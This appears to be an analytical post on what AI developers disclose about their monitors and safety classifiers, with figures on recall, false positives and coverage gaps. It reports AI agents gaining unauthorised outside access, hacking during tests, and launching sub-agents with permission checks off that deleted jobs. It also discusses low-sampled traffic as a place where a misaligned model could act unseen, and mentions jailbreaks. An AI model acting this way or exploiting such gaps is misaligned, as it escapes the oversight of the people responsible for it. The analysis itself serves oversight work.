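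The time developers take to review or discover a model's behaviour varies widely. OpenAI's monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, whereas Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in January.

All five recommendations concern attacks that a company might miss, and none covers precision, the false-positive rate or calibration. A pipeline that sent every transcript to reviewers would get a perfect result on the second recommendation. Its reviewers would be too busy to read carefully, but testing the third recommendation would reveal this only if the testers mixed the synthetic attacks into the reviewers' normal queue. Publishing the number of flags per reviewer, and the share that are real, would fill this gap.

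### Traffic that monitors did not read

Several of the failures that Anthropic has disclosed happened where no monitor was looking. Recall measured on monitored traffic doesn't count these.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has an appendix on monitoring inside the company, including a section on how it evaluates its offline monitors. A security writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors read. The last column below is an illustration, and assumes that the system samples each call to the model independently:

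| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Chance of at least one check in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 99% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% |

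Low sampling rates can be enough to detect repeated misbehavior, because a model that misbehaves in thousands of calls will eventually do so in one that the monitor checks, but they are poor protection against a single harmful act. According to the summary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

The same summary describes a case with no monitoring. An employee whose AI use was outside the logging system gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the incident from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

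#### Contractors without biological classifiers

The largest known gap in monitoring affected the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the August report's finding that about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with models from May 2025 to April 2026 while the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off. The same setting disabled both the blocks and the record of flags, so no reviewer could see that anything was missing.

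Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a few conversations touched on knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. They read all 62 flagged transcripts from other contractor work, so sampling error does not affect the result for that group.

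The red-team transcripts leave more doubt. If 35 of the 378 involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The report acknowledges that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Their requests for dangerous information would have looked like part of the job.

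The result is also more reassuring if the scan's recall was high. A scan that catches 90% of misuse would miss two real cases only 1% of the time. One that catches half would miss four cases 6% of the time, and one that catches a tenth would miss 28 cases about 5% of the time. A recall figure would therefore let readers estimate how many cases there could have been even though the scan found none. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and building a weapon would take sustained help.

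The February report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the contractors' platforms. Because of the discovery, Anthropic now rates that past risk as low. It also sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

#### The search through 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three hacking incidents. An automated search had selected those transcripts, but it missed another set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth known incident in it. The July scan could not have caught this incident, however well it scored transcripts, because it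 did not include the relevant transcript.

The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

One of the incidents consisted of four separate runs, so there were seven harmful runs in all. They made up about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that the first stage passed on, which is acceptable for a stage whose output goes to another model. They made up one in 69 million of all the transcripts searched, but most of those came from settings where such an attack was unlikely. In the first search, six of the 141,000 transcripts were harmful, or about one in 23,500. This base rate is about 3,000 times the rate across all the transcripts searched, and it is more relevant to anyone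 planning another round of such tests.

Finding the four incidents again is limited evidence of the search's recall. Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, and a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi uses the episode to question Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehaviour. In his account, 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access, and Anthropic discovered this only when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic acknowledges that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced models as agents.

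### Figures for misuse classifiers

Disclosures about customers' misuse tend to give a single percentage, and its meaning depends on what the company compared.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation right after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5's assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those it rated high priority. These figures measure agreement with another AI system. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations and never flagged a harmless one, the assessments would catch 78% of that 80%, plus an unknown share of the other 20%, so their true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

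The false-positive rate has the same weakness. If the assessments flag a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts the flag as a false positive. This may happen in practice, since Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Even if the 1% rate is accurate, most flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Claude models because of a jailbreak. When the models returned in July, a new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This figure is recall on one known attack, so it doesn't indicate recall on others. It is also recall per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100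 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account after a few blocks, so recall per attacker would be more informative.

In August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to curb false positives, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports. Suppose the classifier had been blocking 1,000 conversations a day, of which 50 were harmful, and now blocks 150:

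| | Blocks | Harmful conversations blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| After, if only false positives disappeared | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| After, if all blocks fell equally | 150 | 7.5 | 5% |

The 85% figure would be the same whether the change did not reduce recall at all or let through 85% of the harm that the classifier used to stop.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes false positives only by comparison in its summary. The new classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. The card defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Some safeguards deliberately cover work with both good and bad uses, so blocking a virologist's legitimate research can count as correct. Two companies with identical classifiers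 could therefore report different false-positive rates if one has a broader blocking policy.

A count of confirmed cases isn't enough to calculate a classifier's error rates. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such reports in the first half of 2026. A classifier that detects previously unknown images accounted for 2,018 of them, and most of the others came from matching known images. The classifier therefore finds real cases that matching would miss, but the count doesn't show how many cases the classifier misses or how many harmless images it flags.

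### How often models misbehave

Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview provides the nearest thing to a published base rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual model outputs) and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%.

These are rates of detected misconduct. If the monitor's flags were all correct and its recall were 50%, the true rates would be twice as high. The rates also depend on the unit, as false-positive rates do. At a rate of exactly 0.01% per completion, about 5% of tasks with 500 completions would contain at least one attempt to get around a restriction, or fewer if the attempts cluster in a few tasks.

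### Reasons not to publish

The sampling rates could help an attacker, because an insider or a misaligned model would rather act where monitors read 0.2% of the traffic than where they read 25%. Anthropic judged that it could publish these rates, but the August report withholds the details of simple ways to disable the company's monitoring. This is meant to keep them out of search engines and out of the training data of future models, which could use them.

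The argument is weaker for other quantities. Attackers could use recall for each kind of attack to choose which one to use, but a single figure for the whole pipeline would reveal only their overall odds of being caught. A calibration table shows how often cases with a given score were harmful, but not how to get a low score. Precision is a little more sensitive, because attackers who knew that reviewers were already swamped with false positives might try to add more.

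Even where secrecy is justified, companies can withhold more than they need to. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft of the August report. The model wrote that the company had removed all mention of one of the incidents most informative about alignment, and that the company could have described it abstractly. Anthropic called these criticisms fair, as The Next Web notes, but published the report anyway.

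Privacy mainly limits what companies can measure. A small minority of Anthropic's employees have opted out of monitoring, some because they work with user data that needs protections the monitor can't yet provide. OpenAI shows its reviewers only the interactions that seem problematic. To estimate recall, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of conversations that don't seem problematic, and the people in those conversations might reasonably object. Publishing the resulting percentage would reveal nothing about those people.

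Companies also have a commercial reason not to look for gaps and publish them, because doing so can make them seem less safe than a company that doesn't look. The Next Web found nothing comparable from Anthropic's rivals about their own safeguards. Outsiders can reduce this problem by giving credit for disclosure, as thezvi did. He had been sceptical of the risk reports, but found the August one valuable because it revealed failures that the company could have kept to itself.

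Confidential review by an outside organisation could address several of these concerns, if the reviewers get the underlying data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can criticise its reasoning, but they can't relabel a sample of flags or look for misses. METR has wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff for its separate investigation of the hacking incidents. With similar access to everyday traffic, an outside team could estimate recall and precision and publish the results without revealing the monitors' weak points.

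A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an external review of the company's risk reports, but had not demanded one for the August report.

### Reported and missing quantities

A dash in the table below means that the figures above neither include the quantity nor allow a rough calculation of it. Some of those figures come from secondary accounts or summaries, so the original documents may contain more. The calibration column is empty because none of the figures shows how often cases with a given score turned out to be harmful.

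| Disclosure | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Base rate | Calibration | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, February (Anthropic) | 91% to 100% on test attacks, first stage only | — | — | — | — | At least 10% of edits and commands, for over 90% of staff |
| Coding agents, March (Tarre on OpenAI) | 100% of cases that employees reported; unmeasured on real traffic | At most about 0.01% for moderate alerts | — | — | — | Over 99.9% |
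| Mythos Preview, April (*Reckless Agentic Behavior*) | — | — | — | Detected misconduct only, under 0.01% of completions for each type | — | — |
| New jailbreak classifier, July (Poireault) | Over 99% on one technique | — | — | — | — | — |
| Biology blocks, August (Constantin) | — | Blocks down 85%, no rate | — | — | — | — |
| Internal traffic, August (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*) | — | — | — | — | — | 0.02% to 100%, by type of traffic |
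| Contractor traffic, August (The Next Web) | — | About 9 flagged transcripts per million exchanges | No clear misuse in 62 flags from ordinary contractor work | — | — | None at the time, every human message afterwards |
| Search for hacking incidents, September (Anthropic) | 4 of 4 incidents, all known beforehand | 1.9% at the first stage | 7 runs in 9.2 million at the first stage | At least 7 runs in 481 million | — | 481 million transcripts, after an earlier search missed a set |
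| Self-assessment, October (Zhang and colleagues) | 78%, measured against another classifier | 1% | — | — | — | — |
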